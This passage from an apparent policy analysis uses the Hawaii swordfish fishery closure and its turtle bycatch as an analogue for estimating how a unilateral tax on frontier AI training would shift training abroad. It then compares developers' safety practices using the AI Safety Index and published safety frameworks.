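A rough calculation gives a similar result. According to Chan and Pan, the average foreign catch was 5,500 tonnes a year higher during the closure than in the four years before it, while the US catch was 2,800 tonnes lower. Four more years of growth at 617 tonnes a year account for about 2,500 tonnes of the foreign increase. The remaining 3,000 tonnes is slightly more than the fall in the US catch.

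The result depends heavily on the line. Chan and Pan also report that the foreign catch grew by 12 percent a year from 1997 to 2000 and by 10 percent a year during the closure, so compared with those earlier years, growth did not speed up when Hawaii stopped fishing. Growth then slowed to 1 percent a year after the reopening, which fits displacement better. The estimate is also imprecise. Its published t-ratio of 2.82 implies a 95 percent range of about 0.3 to 1.8 tonnes for each tonne lost, even if the line is exactly right.

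The best evidence for displacement may be a pair of maps in Chan and Pan. In 2000, Hawaii's boats caught most of the swordfish in one large block of ocean north of the islands. By 2004 those boats had left, and foreign fleets were fishing there. The foreign boats therefore probably took some of the same fish among the same turtles, although some of those boats may have moved from other waters.

Rausser, Hamilton and colleagues (2008), in *Unintended Consequences*, studied the closure by comparing US consumption of fresh and frozen swordfish. Hawaii's swordfish was sold only fresh, so the closure could reduce only the fresh supply. A 2001 mercury warning from the US Food and Drug Administration should have lowered demand for both kinds. Because fresh consumption fell 23 percent and frozen fell 24 percent, nearly the same amount, Rausser and colleagues concluded that imports had made up for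 all of Hawaii's lost catch.

Fresh imports fell slightly, from an average of 8,633 tonnes a year before the closure to 8,482 during it. Rausser and colleagues argue that imports would have fallen much further, along with demand, if Hawaii had stayed open. Using a model of US demand and of supply from six foreign regions, they estimated that the closure raised imports from the central eastern Pacific by 1,602 tonnes a year, with a 95 percent range of 868 to 2,337. Hawaii's catch fell by 2,800 tonnes, so activity leakage was about 57 percent if every extra tonne imported was also an extra tonne caught.

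### How many turtles did each fleet hook?

Rausser and colleagues estimated that the closure led to a net increase of 2,882 turtle interactions a year. An interaction means that a turtle was hooked or tangled, not necessarily killed. Hawaii's boats had 0.17 interactions per tonne of swordfish before the closure, and the foreign boats that replaced them had about 2. The foreign boats' k was therefore about 12, and the fishery's risk leakage, measured in turtle interactions, was more than 600 percent.

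The foreign rate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 0.1 to 13.3 turtle interactions per tonne. At the low end, foreign boats had fewer interactions per tonne than Hawaii's, and risk leakage was only about a third. Much of the foreign data came from an experiment with different types of hook, in which researchers often moved on from places where they found few turtles. This would make the rate too high, but other studies in Costa Rica found even higher rates. The net figure is also about 200 too high, because it subtracts the turtles saved on only the 1,602 tonnes that moved abroad and leaves out the rest of Hawaii's lost catch.

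Chan and Pan used separate rates for each country and reached much lower figures. They estimated 2,270 turtle interactions in the North and Central Pacific in 2012. They then estimated what would happen if Hawaii's boats went from about 1,400 sets of the line a year back to their historical peak of 5,500. Hawaii would catch 3,905 more tonnes, foreign boats would catch 3,905 fewer, and turtle interactions would fall by 260, or 11 percent. If every fleet instead matched Hawaii's rate, with no change in where the fishing took place, interactions would fall by 1,878, or 83 percent.

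This simulation uses Hawaii's average turtle rate for 2005 to 2012, after the fishery changed its gear. The new gear and rules had cut the rate by 90 percent for loggerhead turtles and 83 percent for leatherbacks. The 2001 closure stopped boats that still used the old gear. The table shows how much the difference in gear changes the comparison, in turtle interactions per 1,000 tonnes of swordfish. The foreign rate in the last two rows follows from the simulation's results.

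| Hawaii's gear | Source of the foreign rate | Hawaii | Abroad | Intensity ratio k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Rausser and colleagues | 170 | about 2,000 | about 12 |
| Old | Chan and Pan | 170 | about 80 | about 0.5 |
| New | Chan and Pan | 12.5 | about 80 | about 6 |

The middle row is the right one for judging the closure with Chan and Pan's data, and it reverses their conclusion that the closure probably raised turtle bycatch. With the old gear, 3,905 more tonnes from Hawaii would have added about 660 interactions there and removed about 310 abroad, so closing the fishery would have reduced bycatch even if foreign catch had replaced Hawaii's tonne for tonne. Estimating Hawaii's old rate from the 83 and 90 percent cuts gives a lower figure, about 75 to 125 interactions per 1,000 tonnes, which brings the added and removed interactions closer to equal. Foreign boats may also have had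 more interactions per tonne in 2001 than in 2012, because a 2010 international rule required them to take some steps to protect turtles.

The two foreign rates differ by a factor of about 25. Part of the difference is real, since Rausser and colleagues studied a smaller region with different fleets. But both rates are based on only a few studies, and Chan and Pan had to use rates from other countries for fleets with no data.

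### The case against displacement

Scorse, Richards and King (2017), in *The Market Transfer Effect in the Hawaiian Longline Fishery*, argue that there is too little evidence that the closure made anyone abroad fish more. They accept that foreign catches rose during the closure but attribute the rise to other causes.

Their main example is Spain, which they think supplied most of the extra US imports, partly through Panama. Panama's own boats caught about 225 tonnes a year in the eastern Pacific, yet it sold the United States more than 1,000 tonnes in both 2003 and 2004. Between 2000 and 2006, Spain's fishing industry received about $2.4 billion in subsidies from the EU and the Spanish government. It built 50 new vessels, all longer than 30 meters, when most older ones were under 25. Demand also rose, as Europeans worried about mad cow disease ate less beef and more fish. Both changes began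 before the Hawaii closure and were unrelated to it.

Scorse and colleagues also point out that the two fleets fish different stocks. Hawaii's boats work in the North Pacific and Spain's in the southeast Pacific. Swordfish that scientists tagged off Chile stayed in the southeast Pacific, and genetic research suggests that the ocean has four separate stocks. Spain's boats were therefore unlikely to catch the swordfish that Hawaii's boats left in the water.

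They argue that if foreign boats had been filling a gap left by Hawaii, foreign catches should have fallen when Hawaii's fishery reopened. Instead, Spain's average catch in the eastern Pacific rose from 4,802 tonnes a year during the closure to 8,204 in 2005–2013. Taiwan, China and Chile also caught more on average after the reopening than during the closure.

Chan and Pan think displacement also took place in the western and central Pacific, but Scorse and colleagues find that only two countries there caught more swordfish during the closure. Taiwan's increase came mostly from a growing tuna fleet that caught swordfish by accident. The Philippines' increase came from small inshore boats using single-hook hand lines, which rarely catch turtles. Scorse and colleagues attribute Chan and Pan's correlation to a US catch that was falling while the foreign catch was rising for unrelated reasons.

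The Spanish evidence seriously weakens Rausser and colleagues' estimate. Their model measures the closure with a variable that is switched on from 2001 to 2004, so anything else that raised exports in those years counts as an effect of the closure. They included a measure of fleet movements, which may capture some of Spain's expansion. But the catch in the eastern Pacific rose by about 7,500 tonnes a year during the closure, more than two and a half times what Hawaii lost, and most of the increase was in the south, where Spain fishes.

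It matters less for this estimate that the stocks are separate. Rausser and colleagues argue that the closure increases foreign fishing mainly because American buyers need a new supplier, which can be in any ocean. But if Spain's catch depended on subsidies, American buyers may have taken fish that would otherwise have gone to Europe, without causing any extra fishing.

Spain is not among the main fishing countries in Chan and Pan's region, so the subsidies and the separate southern stock have little bearing on their result. The argument about the reopening is also weaker than it looks. Hawaii's catch recovered by about 1,300 tonnes a year after 2004, but the rest of the US Pacific catch fell by about the same amount, partly because a new rule stopped West Coast boats from fishing for swordfish on the high seas. The total US Pacific catch was 2,047 tonnes a year during the closure and 2,010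 after it. Because the total US catch did not recover, foreign boats had no reason to cut back.

Scorse and colleagues' strongest point against Chan and Pan is that two trends moving in opposite directions are weak evidence that one caused the other. An earlier memorandum by Chan and Pan reports that, across the whole Pacific, the foreign catch was 41,000 tonnes higher in the four years of the closure than in the four years before, while the US catch was 11,000 tonnes lower. One-for-one replacement of the US catch can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the foreign increase, and the rest must have had other causes.

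Groups with a stake in the answer funded research on both sides. The Hawaii Longline Association paid for Rausser and colleagues' study, and Earthjustice, an environmental law group, paid for an earlier version of Scorse and colleagues' paper. Pan works for the US agency that regulates the fishery.

Some displacement probably happened, since foreign boats moved into waters that Hawaii's boats had left and American demand for swordfish did not disappear. Foreign boats could have replaced anything from a small part of the lost catch to all of it. Whether the closure hurt turtles is even less certain, because nobody knows which fleet was hooking more of them per tonne in 2001. The evidence that a closure would hurt turtles is stronger for the fishery as it was after 2004. With k at about 6, closing it again would hurt them if foreign boats replaced more than about a sixth of the lost catch,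 and even the low end of Chan and Pan's range is above that.

### When the boats themselves moved

An earlier limit on swordfish led to a different kind of leakage, in which the same operators continue elsewhere. In 1991 the United States capped its Atlantic catch at 4,163 tonnes because stocks were in trouble. Rausser and colleagues report that Atlantic landings fell 46 percent in a year, from 6,603 to 3,551 tonnes. The total US catch still grew until 1994, because boats in the Pacific caught more. The Pacific's share of the US catch rose from 24 percent in the ten years before the cap to 66 percent in the ten years after it.

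That looks like activity leakage of 100 percent or more, but the cap was not the only cause. Nearly 100 longline boats had already moved from the East Coast to Hawaii in the late 1980s as Atlantic swordfish became scarce. They helped build the fleet that regulators closed in 2001.

The 2001 closure caused much less movement of this kind. About 20 of Hawaii's boats moved to California, where 40 had already been landing their catch for half the year, and California's total catch did not rise. Other US fisheries had catch limits or expected stricter turtle rules soon. The United States could block these moves because it regulated both the fishery the boats were leaving and the ones they might join, but it had no such power over Japanese or Taiwanese boats.

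### What carries over to AI

The carbon measurements can at best suggest a figure for activity leakage. The table shows how much riskier foreign training would have to be for a tax to raise total risk, if AI training moved abroad at the rates Misch and Wingender found for carbon.

| Rate borrowed from | Activity leakage | Tax raises total risk if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 percent | 15 |
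| China | 14 percent | 7 |
| EU's 14 older members and Britain | 15 percent | 7 |
| Average country | 25 percent | 4 |
| Luxembourg | 44 percent | 2.3 |

The American figure doesn't carry over well to AI, because several of the reasons for low carbon leakage don't hold there. A carbon price falls on power stations and home heating as well as on steel, while a training tax falls on one industry. Governments can exempt steelworks and still cut emissions elsewhere, but if they exempt the developers most likely to leave, there may be little frontier training left to tax. Transport costs protect local cement makers from foreign competition, but a developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it over the internet in another.

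Frontier AI also resembles the industry in Babiker's model. There are few developers, each spends heavily on training before selling anything, and many customers can switch between models. In the textbook formula, one foreign rival replaces half of what home firms give up, so if k is 3, risk leakage would be 150 percent. With four rivals, it would be 240 percent.

But the formula describes sales, and the tax is on training. A foreign developer that gains customers can often serve them with a model it has already trained. Whether it also trains more depends on whether the extra revenue makes a bigger run worthwhile and whether it can get the chips. Similarly, a rise in swordfish imports doesn't necessarily mean that more swordfish were caught.

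Subsidies could break the link between a tax in one country and training in others for AI too. If a foreign government decides how much its developers train and pays for it, a tax elsewhere may have very little effect on that amount, even if foreign training grows quickly afterwards.

The swordfish case also shows that k can change quickly. Hawaii's boats went from possibly worse than the foreign average to about six times better within a few years, because they changed their hooks and bait and followed stricter rules. An estimate of k for AI can go out of date just as fast. If a government taxes training before its developers have become more careful, the runs it removes may be no safer than the ones that replace them.

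Turtles are also much easier to count than AI catastrophes. Observers recorded every turtle that Hawaii's swordfish boats hooked after 2004. Researchers had some counts from foreign boats, yet their foreign rates still differ by a factor of 25. For AI, any figure for k has to come from indirect evidence, such as how developers test and secure their models.

A closure also differs from a tax. Hawaii's closure stopped nearly all of its swordfishing at once, by careful and careless boats alike, so we can learn little from it about which boats would have stopped first under a charge per tonne. Foreign boats could also gain in two ways, by serving the customers Hawaii lost and by catching the fish it left in the water. An AI tax would likewise leave customers for foreign developers to serve. The closest equivalent to the uncaught fish would be the chips that home developers no longer buy, if foreign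 developers can buy them instead.

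## How much frontier training would move, and by which route?

A tax that only one country charges would probably move little frontier training in its first two years, because few data centers abroad are big enough to take it. Later, anywhere from a tenth to three quarters of the training lost at home could reappear abroad. Training can reach another country in three ways:

- A home developer trains its next model in a foreign data center. Its staff, tests and security rules go with the run, though some of the home country's laws may not.
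- The whole company leaves. Its practices may survive the move, but the home government loses most of its power to enforce them.
- Foreign rivals train more because home developers face higher costs. The extra runs follow the rivals' own practices.

Only the expansion of rivals hands training to a different, possibly less careful developer. Using a foreign data center mostly just moves the machines.

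### Where frontier training takes place

There is no public count of frontier training by country, so the best available guide is the location of the most powerful AI chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, China 14 percent and the EU less than 5 percent. That leaves about 11 percent for all countries other than the United States and China, including those in the EU. The US share is close to the home share in the worked example, where home developers do 1,000 of 1,300 units, or about 77 percent.

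Few of the foreign sites could handle a frontier run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a 100-megawatt data center too small for frontier training today. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 chips on more than 200 megawatts by December 2025. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the Amazon-Anthropic cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana.

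Computing power looks more evenly spread across countries when measured by the number of cloud regions (groups of data centers where companies rent out computers). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research that found GPUs in the cloud regions of 30 countries, with 49 such regions in the United States and China combined and 52 in the rest of the world. But a region can be small, and some offer only chips suited to running finished models.

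If training is spread across countries in the same way as computing power, a US tax that cuts American training by a tenth would remove 7.5 percentage points of the world total. If 40 percent of that reappeared outside the United States and China, those countries would have to host 3 more points on top of their current 11, an increase of more than a quarter.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A company with sites in several countries could move training abroad faster by using its existing foreign sites to train models and its home sites to serve users. This works only if a foreign site is already large enough for a frontier run.

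Foreign capacity is growing, though. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, lists a $15 billion commitment by Google in India, a site with 50,000 GPUs in Armenia and a proposed $25 billion OpenAI complex in Argentina. Foreign direct investment in data centers exceeded $310 billion worldwide in 2025. By the time a tax took effect in 2028, capacity would be distributed very differently across countries than in the 2025 figures.

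### Would a tax outweigh the other costs of going abroad?

Lokshin built a model of trade in computing power and fitted it to 85 countries. Chips and other hardware make up about 90 percent of the cost of a unit of compute and cost about the same everywhere. Production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, mainly because of electricity and buildings.

To compare taxes with that gap, suppose the same amount of compute costs $100 in the cheapest country and $120 in the most expensive. The table shows the cost at home under three tax rates, each charged on the full cost of the compute.

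| Tax rate | Home was the cheapest country | Home was in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 |
| 5 percent | $105 | $115.50 |
| 20 percent | $120 | $132 |
| 50 percent | $150 | $165 |

A 5 percent tax leaves the cost of training in the home country within the normal range across countries. At 20 percent, even if the home country was the cheapest before the tax, training there costs as much as in the most expensive country. At 50 percent, it costs a quarter more than in any other country, and production costs alone would favor training almost anywhere else.

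But production costs don't decide where data centers go. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest place to produce in Lokshin's model, yet it has 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centers. The developing countries that attract the most investment, Malaysia, India and Brazil, rank in the middle on cost. Lokshin attributes this to trust, regulation and finance. Buyers in rich countries worry about how a foreign government will treat their data and contracts, which the model counts as an extra cost. Borrowing is also expensive for local operators. If a local operator pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a big American cloud company, each GPU-hour costs it about $0.29 more, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers.

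In the model, these frictions eliminate nearly all of developing countries' potential exports to rich ones. They would do much less to stop a taxing country's own developers from moving training abroad. An American company that builds in Finland or Canada brings its own capital and managers and deals with a government it already trusts.

The model also covers computing services as a whole, and much of that business is running finished models for users. Lokshin assumes that distance hampers running models, because replies arrive later, but not training them. In the notes to the model's data files, *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026), he calls computing the tradable sector most sensitive to small policy frictions. A tax on training is one such friction, and it falls on the part of the business that can move most easily.

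Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model gives a second way to judge the size of a tax. It estimates the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, and the figure for the United States is about $10 billion. A year's delay lowers the U.S. value by $550 million, or 5.5 percent, and moves the country from second place to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million.

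In the same model, a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a center's value, so a tax that took 5 percent of revenue should lower that value by roughly as much. That is a larger loss than a one-year delay causes, and slightly larger than the Emirates' 7.8 percent disadvantage to the United States in the paper's scenario of a long war with Iran. If the effect grows in proportion, a 20 percent tax would lower the center's value by about a third.

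These figures assume that the center does only taxable training for its whole life. One that spent half its time serving users would lose half as much. Speed may also matter more to developers than it does in the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that an earlier start also gives a developer stronger models and better tools for building the next generation. A developer in a close race might therefore pay a 5 percent tax at home rather than wait an extra year for a site abroad.

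### What research tax credits suggest

Company research spending is probably the closest activity to frontier training for which economists have measured responses to tax. Daniel Wilson's 2009 study of US state tax credits for research and development found that when a state made research 1 percent cheaper, research there eventually rose by about 2.5 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from other states, so activity leakage between states was close to 100 percent.

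That figure is probably too high for AI training that has to cross a national border. A company that moves research from Ohio to Texas keeps the same currency, federal law and immigration rules, and its engineers can drive to the new site. The 7 percent that Misch and Wingender found for US carbon emissions is probably too low, since many emissions come from activities that cannot move at all. AI training lies between the two, likely closer to research, because a developer can send code and data to a distant site in hours.

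The response also takes time. A 2002 study of nine countries by Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen found that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised research spending by about 1 percent in the short run and nearly 10 percent in the long run. Research budgets are mostly salaries, which companies adjust slowly. Training depends on data centers, which are also slow to build, but chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years, so companies must regularly decide where to put new ones.

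### What happens to care when the machines move

A developer that trains abroad keeps its own tests and can stop a run from its home office. It must still follow home-country laws that apply to the company or to any model it sells at home, but not those that apply to the training site, such as inspection requirements or physical security standards.

The host government also gains some power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a country that hosts data centers can make their operators work with local partners and encourage them to share knowledge. Operating there can also expose companies to new dangers. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

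In some deals, moving training abroad also helps a possible rival. Leicht, in *The Future of AI Export Deals*, describes OpenAI's Stargate project in the Emirates as having enough chips to do almost anything. The local partner, G42, wants to use it to serve the region and to train its own models. An American developer that trained there to avoid a tax might keep its own standards while paying for capacity that G42 later uses under different ones. If so, treating the move as only a change of location understates the risk.

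### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

The US government may try to stop companies from building data centers abroad, for reasons unrelated to a training tax. Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that on November 20, 2026, President Trump said American companies building data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". Trump argued that China would otherwise take all of them, and said he would not allow a proposed data center in Finland.

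He probably meant Google's. The company had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in Finnish data centers (Euronews, *Google to invest €13bn in Finnish data centres in major European push*, 2026). That is about 2 percent of what the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026. Trump criticized the plan within days. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said he was not very worried (Suopanki, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*, 2026).

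Trump gave no rate, start date or list of companies, and said he had not yet told his officials. No order or bill appears to have followed by early December. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask for its approval. A ban might be legally easier for him than a tax, because emergency powers let a president block transactions, but the courts have already ruled against tariffs he imposed under those powers.

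Bragg also notes that companies need some data centers abroad for reliability, for fast replies and to obey laws that require them to process data locally. Companies can meet all three needs by running models abroad without training them there. A government that wanted to keep training at home could therefore allow foreign centers that only serve users, if it could tell whether the chips were being used for training.

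### Could a company leave altogether?

To escape the US government's reach, a frontier developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and models abroad. The government could probably block the move using powers that need no vote in Congress.

Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can tighten by order. A company that ships its own chips abroad is exporting them, even if nobody sells them. If the company left its chips behind and tried to buy new ones, officials could press chip makers not to supply it, because those firms depend on American equipment and software. The US government has used the same regulations against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

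Money would be just as hard to move. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an unusual threat from abroad can freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign party. Banks that want to do business in the United States would have to comply, so a company that defied the order might struggle even to pay its staff. It would also lose its American investors. Crunchbase put venture capital in 2025 at about $340 billion in the US and $58 billion in Europe.

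The same law could cover transfers of code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Researchers could still leave one by one, but what they remember would not replace the weights. A company could hardly move in secret, since the move would involve hundreds of people and a lot of hardware. The government would have strong political reasons to act, because leaders of both parties treat the American lead in AI as a matter of national security.

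One objection to this argument is that many developers rent computing power, so a company could move its headquarters to Europe without moving any chips. But if it kept training in American data centers, it would still owe the training tax, and the government could still cut it off. Moving headquarters matters more for taxes on profits than for a tax on training.

Export rules may not currently cover model weights, so a company could send them abroad legally. But a president could close this gap quickly once a company announced that it was leaving.

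A third objection is that Washington has been relaxed about the spread of AI hardware, allowing some chip sales to China and letting American companies build in the Gulf. But selling chips keeps the profits in the United States, and the government can stop sales later much more easily than it can bring back a company that has left.

A gradual departure would be harder to prevent. Most of today's chips will be obsolete within a few years, so where new data centers are built matters more than where existing ones are. Staff can also leave gradually. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral, and foreign companies hire from American laboratories with little objection from Washington. But a slow shift consists of home developers building abroad and foreign rivals growing, so it should be counted under those routes.

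Companies may also become easier to move as AI does more of their work. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI agents can move between data centers in a way that human employees can't, so firms that rely on them will have more choice about where to operate. As an example of how quickly companies respond, it cites Tesla and SpaceX, which reincorporated in Texas after a ruling made it easier to leave Delaware. Those moves changed little beyond the companies' legal home, and both stayed within the United States, so they are weak evidence of how readily a laboratory would move. The article accepts that headquarters, managers, shareholders and access to large markets still limit where firms can go.

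All of this depends on the taxing country being the United States. Britain or Canada could not threaten the world's chip makers or cut a company off from most international banks, so a developer based there could leave much more easily, and other governments might compete to attract it. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to use AI rules to promote their national interests and companies to respond strategically.

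### How much would foreign rivals expand?

A foreign rival can gain from the tax by winning customers from home developers that have raised prices or delayed a model, and by buying chips that those developers no longer want.

A training tax may send fewer chips to foreign buyers than the fall in training suggests, because it leaves the running of models untaxed and a home developer that cancels a run can use the same chips to serve its customers. US export controls also limit which chips China can buy, and China makes few of its own. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip production was 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025, and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. If Chinese developers already use every advanced chip they can get, an American tax gives them more customers without letting them train much more.

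Cost is another barrier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that a frontier model in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion. Few foreign companies can pay that, and a tax on their American rivals would not change this unless it brought the foreign companies a lot of new revenue. Reproducing older models is much cheaper. By the paper's figures, a developer in 2026 could spend under $10 million to reproduce a 2023 model that originally took tens of millions to train, so a determined state can always build an older model. Extra training of older models adds less risk if most of the danger is at the frontier.

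There are also reasons to expect a larger response. In the worked example, foreign developers do 300 units of training, so 36 more would be a 12 percent increase. Lokshin cites an estimate that the compute used to train AI models has doubled every six months since 2010. At that pace, 12 percent is about one month's growth. Foreign developers with enough chips and money could expand by that much without doing anything unusual.

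In the textbook model of competition between a few firms, four rivals replace 80 percent of lost sales. That is a rough upper limit on the share of lost training they would replace, because only part of the extra sales would lead to more training. No one has measured how large that part is. If it were half, four rivals would replace 40 percent of the lost training.

The tax may also be too small to change the market. At 20 percent, it adds $200 million to a $1 billion run. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, and some would pay the tax. Domestic training would then fall only slightly, and rivals would have little lost training to replace.

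### A range for each route

The ranges below are judgments based on this evidence, and no study has measured any of them directly. They assume a US tax of about 20 percent of the cost of compute, charged only on training inside the United States.

| Route | First two years | After several years |
|---|---|---|
| Home developers train in foreign data centers | 0 to 10 percent of the training lost at home | 10 to 60 percent |
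| A company leaves | about 0 | 0 to 5 percent |
| Foreign rivals train more | 0 to 10 percent of the training that home developers cancel outright | 0 to 40 percent |

The upper figure for foreign data centers is well below the near-100 percent that Wilson found between states, because borders, slow construction and the government's hostility to building abroad would keep some training from moving. The lower figure allows for developers that would rather pay the tax than lose time. The true figure is probably near the low end at a tax rate of 5 percent, and could exceed the range at 50 percent. If home developers owed the tax wherever they trained, hardly any training would move by this route.

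The figure for departing companies is low because a company is unlikely to leave and would shrink if it did. Suppose a company that does a quarter of home training, or 250 units, has a 5 percent chance of leaving, and could do only a tenth as much abroad without its chips and bankers. The expected increase abroad is 5 percent of 25, or 1.25 units, compared with 100 units lost at home. The figure could be many times higher for a smaller taxing country.

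The range for rivals applies only to canceled training. A home developer that moves its run to Finland still has its new model, so it leaves no gap for others to fill. More relocation therefore leaves less training for rivals to replace, and the upper limits of the two routes can't be added together. If 60 of the 100 units lost at home move to foreign data centers, rivals can replace at most 40 percent of the remaining 40 units, or 16 units.

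The next table applies the ranges to the worked example, where the tax removes 100 units at home and total risk starts at 1,900. It assumes that home developers are as careful abroad as at home, with an intensity of 1, and that foreign rivals have an intensity of 3.

| Case | Moved by home developers | Added by rivals | Activity leakage | Risk leakage | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little moves | 10 | 0 | 10 percent | 10 percent | 1,810 |
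| Middle case | 30 | 10 | 40 percent | 60 percent | 1,860 |
| Much relocation, strong rivals | 60 | 16 | 76 percent | 108 percent | 1,908 |
| Little relocation, strong rivals | 10 | 36 | 46 percent | 118 percent | 1,918 |

Activity leakage in the middle case is 40 percent, the same as in the original example, but the tax now lowers total risk because the same developers still do most of the training that moves. The last row has much less activity leakage than the row above it but a worse result, because rivals do most of the extra training.

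A penalty on foreign data centers, like the one Trump has threatened, would bring some relocated runs back home and stop others. A run that returns leaves total risk unchanged if its developer is equally careful in both places. Each unit of canceled training lowers risk by 1, and each unit that rivals add in response raises it by 3. At these intensities, the penalty would reduce total risk only if rivals replaced less than a third of the canceled training.

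The results are sensitive to both intensities. If home developers were somewhat less careful abroad, with an intensity of 1.5, risk leakage would be 75 percent in the middle case and 138 percent in the case with the most relocation. If foreign rivals were only twice as risky as home developers, and home developers were as careful abroad as at home, the last two rows would fall to 92 and 82 percent.

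## How much do AI developers differ in care?

The estimates of leakage by route assumed that foreign rivals create three times as much risk per unit of training as home developers. Nobody has measured this ratio, k. For a tax in the United States, indirect evidence suggests that k is above 1 for most of the rivals that would expand, but defensible values range from about 0.5 to 17. The gap between the best and worst American developers is wider than the gap between the average American company and the average foreign one, so k depends heavily on which company cancels a run and which one adds it.

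### What a direct measurement would take

To calculate k directly, a government would need each developer's chance of catastrophe per unit of training. It can't get this by counting past catastrophes. Even after three million runs without a catastrophe, it could conclude only that the risk was probably below one in a million per run, and developers have done far fewer than three million frontier runs.

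It helps to split risk intensity into two parts:

ρ = h × (1 − c)

Here h is the danger of a unit of training if the developer took no precautions, and c is the share of that danger that the developer's care removes. Suppose h is the same everywhere and care removes twice as large a share of the danger at home as abroad. If it removes 80 percent at home and 40 percent abroad, then 20 percent remains at home and 60 percent abroad, so k is 3. If it removes 30 percent at home and 15 percent abroad, then 70 and 85 percent remain, so k is only about 1.2.

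Outsiders can't observe c, only some of what developers do, such as the tests they publish and the requests their models refuse. These proxies show who takes more precautions, but k also depends on how well the precautions work.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains covering 37 indicators. A company's score is the average of its domain grades, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

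| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US (head office in London) | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
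| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the four foreign ones 0.64, a ratio of 2.8. Using only the four domains closest to severe risk (risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance) raises the ratio to more than 11, because the foreign companies have almost no points there. Neither ratio is k, because a ratio of scores grows without limit as the foreign average approaches zero, but the danger from those companies does not.

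To get from scores to k, we have to assume how fast risk falls as the score rises. The answer changes a lot with the assumption:

| Assumption | k, average foreign company against average American one |
|---|---|
| Risk falls in a straight line, and a perfect score removes half of it | 1.2 |
| Risk falls in a straight line, and a perfect score removes all of it | 1.5 |
| Each grade point halves the risk | 2.2 |
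| Each grade point cuts the risk tenfold | 14 |

The reviewers' grades and comments support the lower figures for the largest risks. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very capable systems, was a D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". If even the best plans remove little of the danger, a company without a plan can't be many times more dangerous than a company with one.

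The index has other weaknesses as a guide to k. The institute says it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and one of the six domains is about sharing information. The index does not grade how well companies protect their models against theft, because they rarely disclose it. Several indicators, such as watermarks, user privacy and military contracts, have little to do with how dangerous a training run is. Answering the institute's survey also counts toward the score, and only five companies did so: Z.ai and every American company except xAI. To reduce bias, the institute gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain.

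Grades can also change within months. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also describes this retreat. Willingness to stop is part of care, and in this respect the American leaders have moved closer to rivals that never made such a pledge.

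### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's statement of which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian company, to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54 percent.

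DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published no framework. There is no reason to think that a company's score equals the share of the danger it removes, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, and a company may do less than it promises or more than it writes down. If the scores did work that way, and companies with no framework removed none of the danger, a score of 34 percent would make k equal to 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5, and the median score would make it 1.2.

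The frameworks also leave out the number that matters most for k, which is how much risk the company would accept. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining it, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Large developers also have a legal reason to be vague, because under California law they can owe up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

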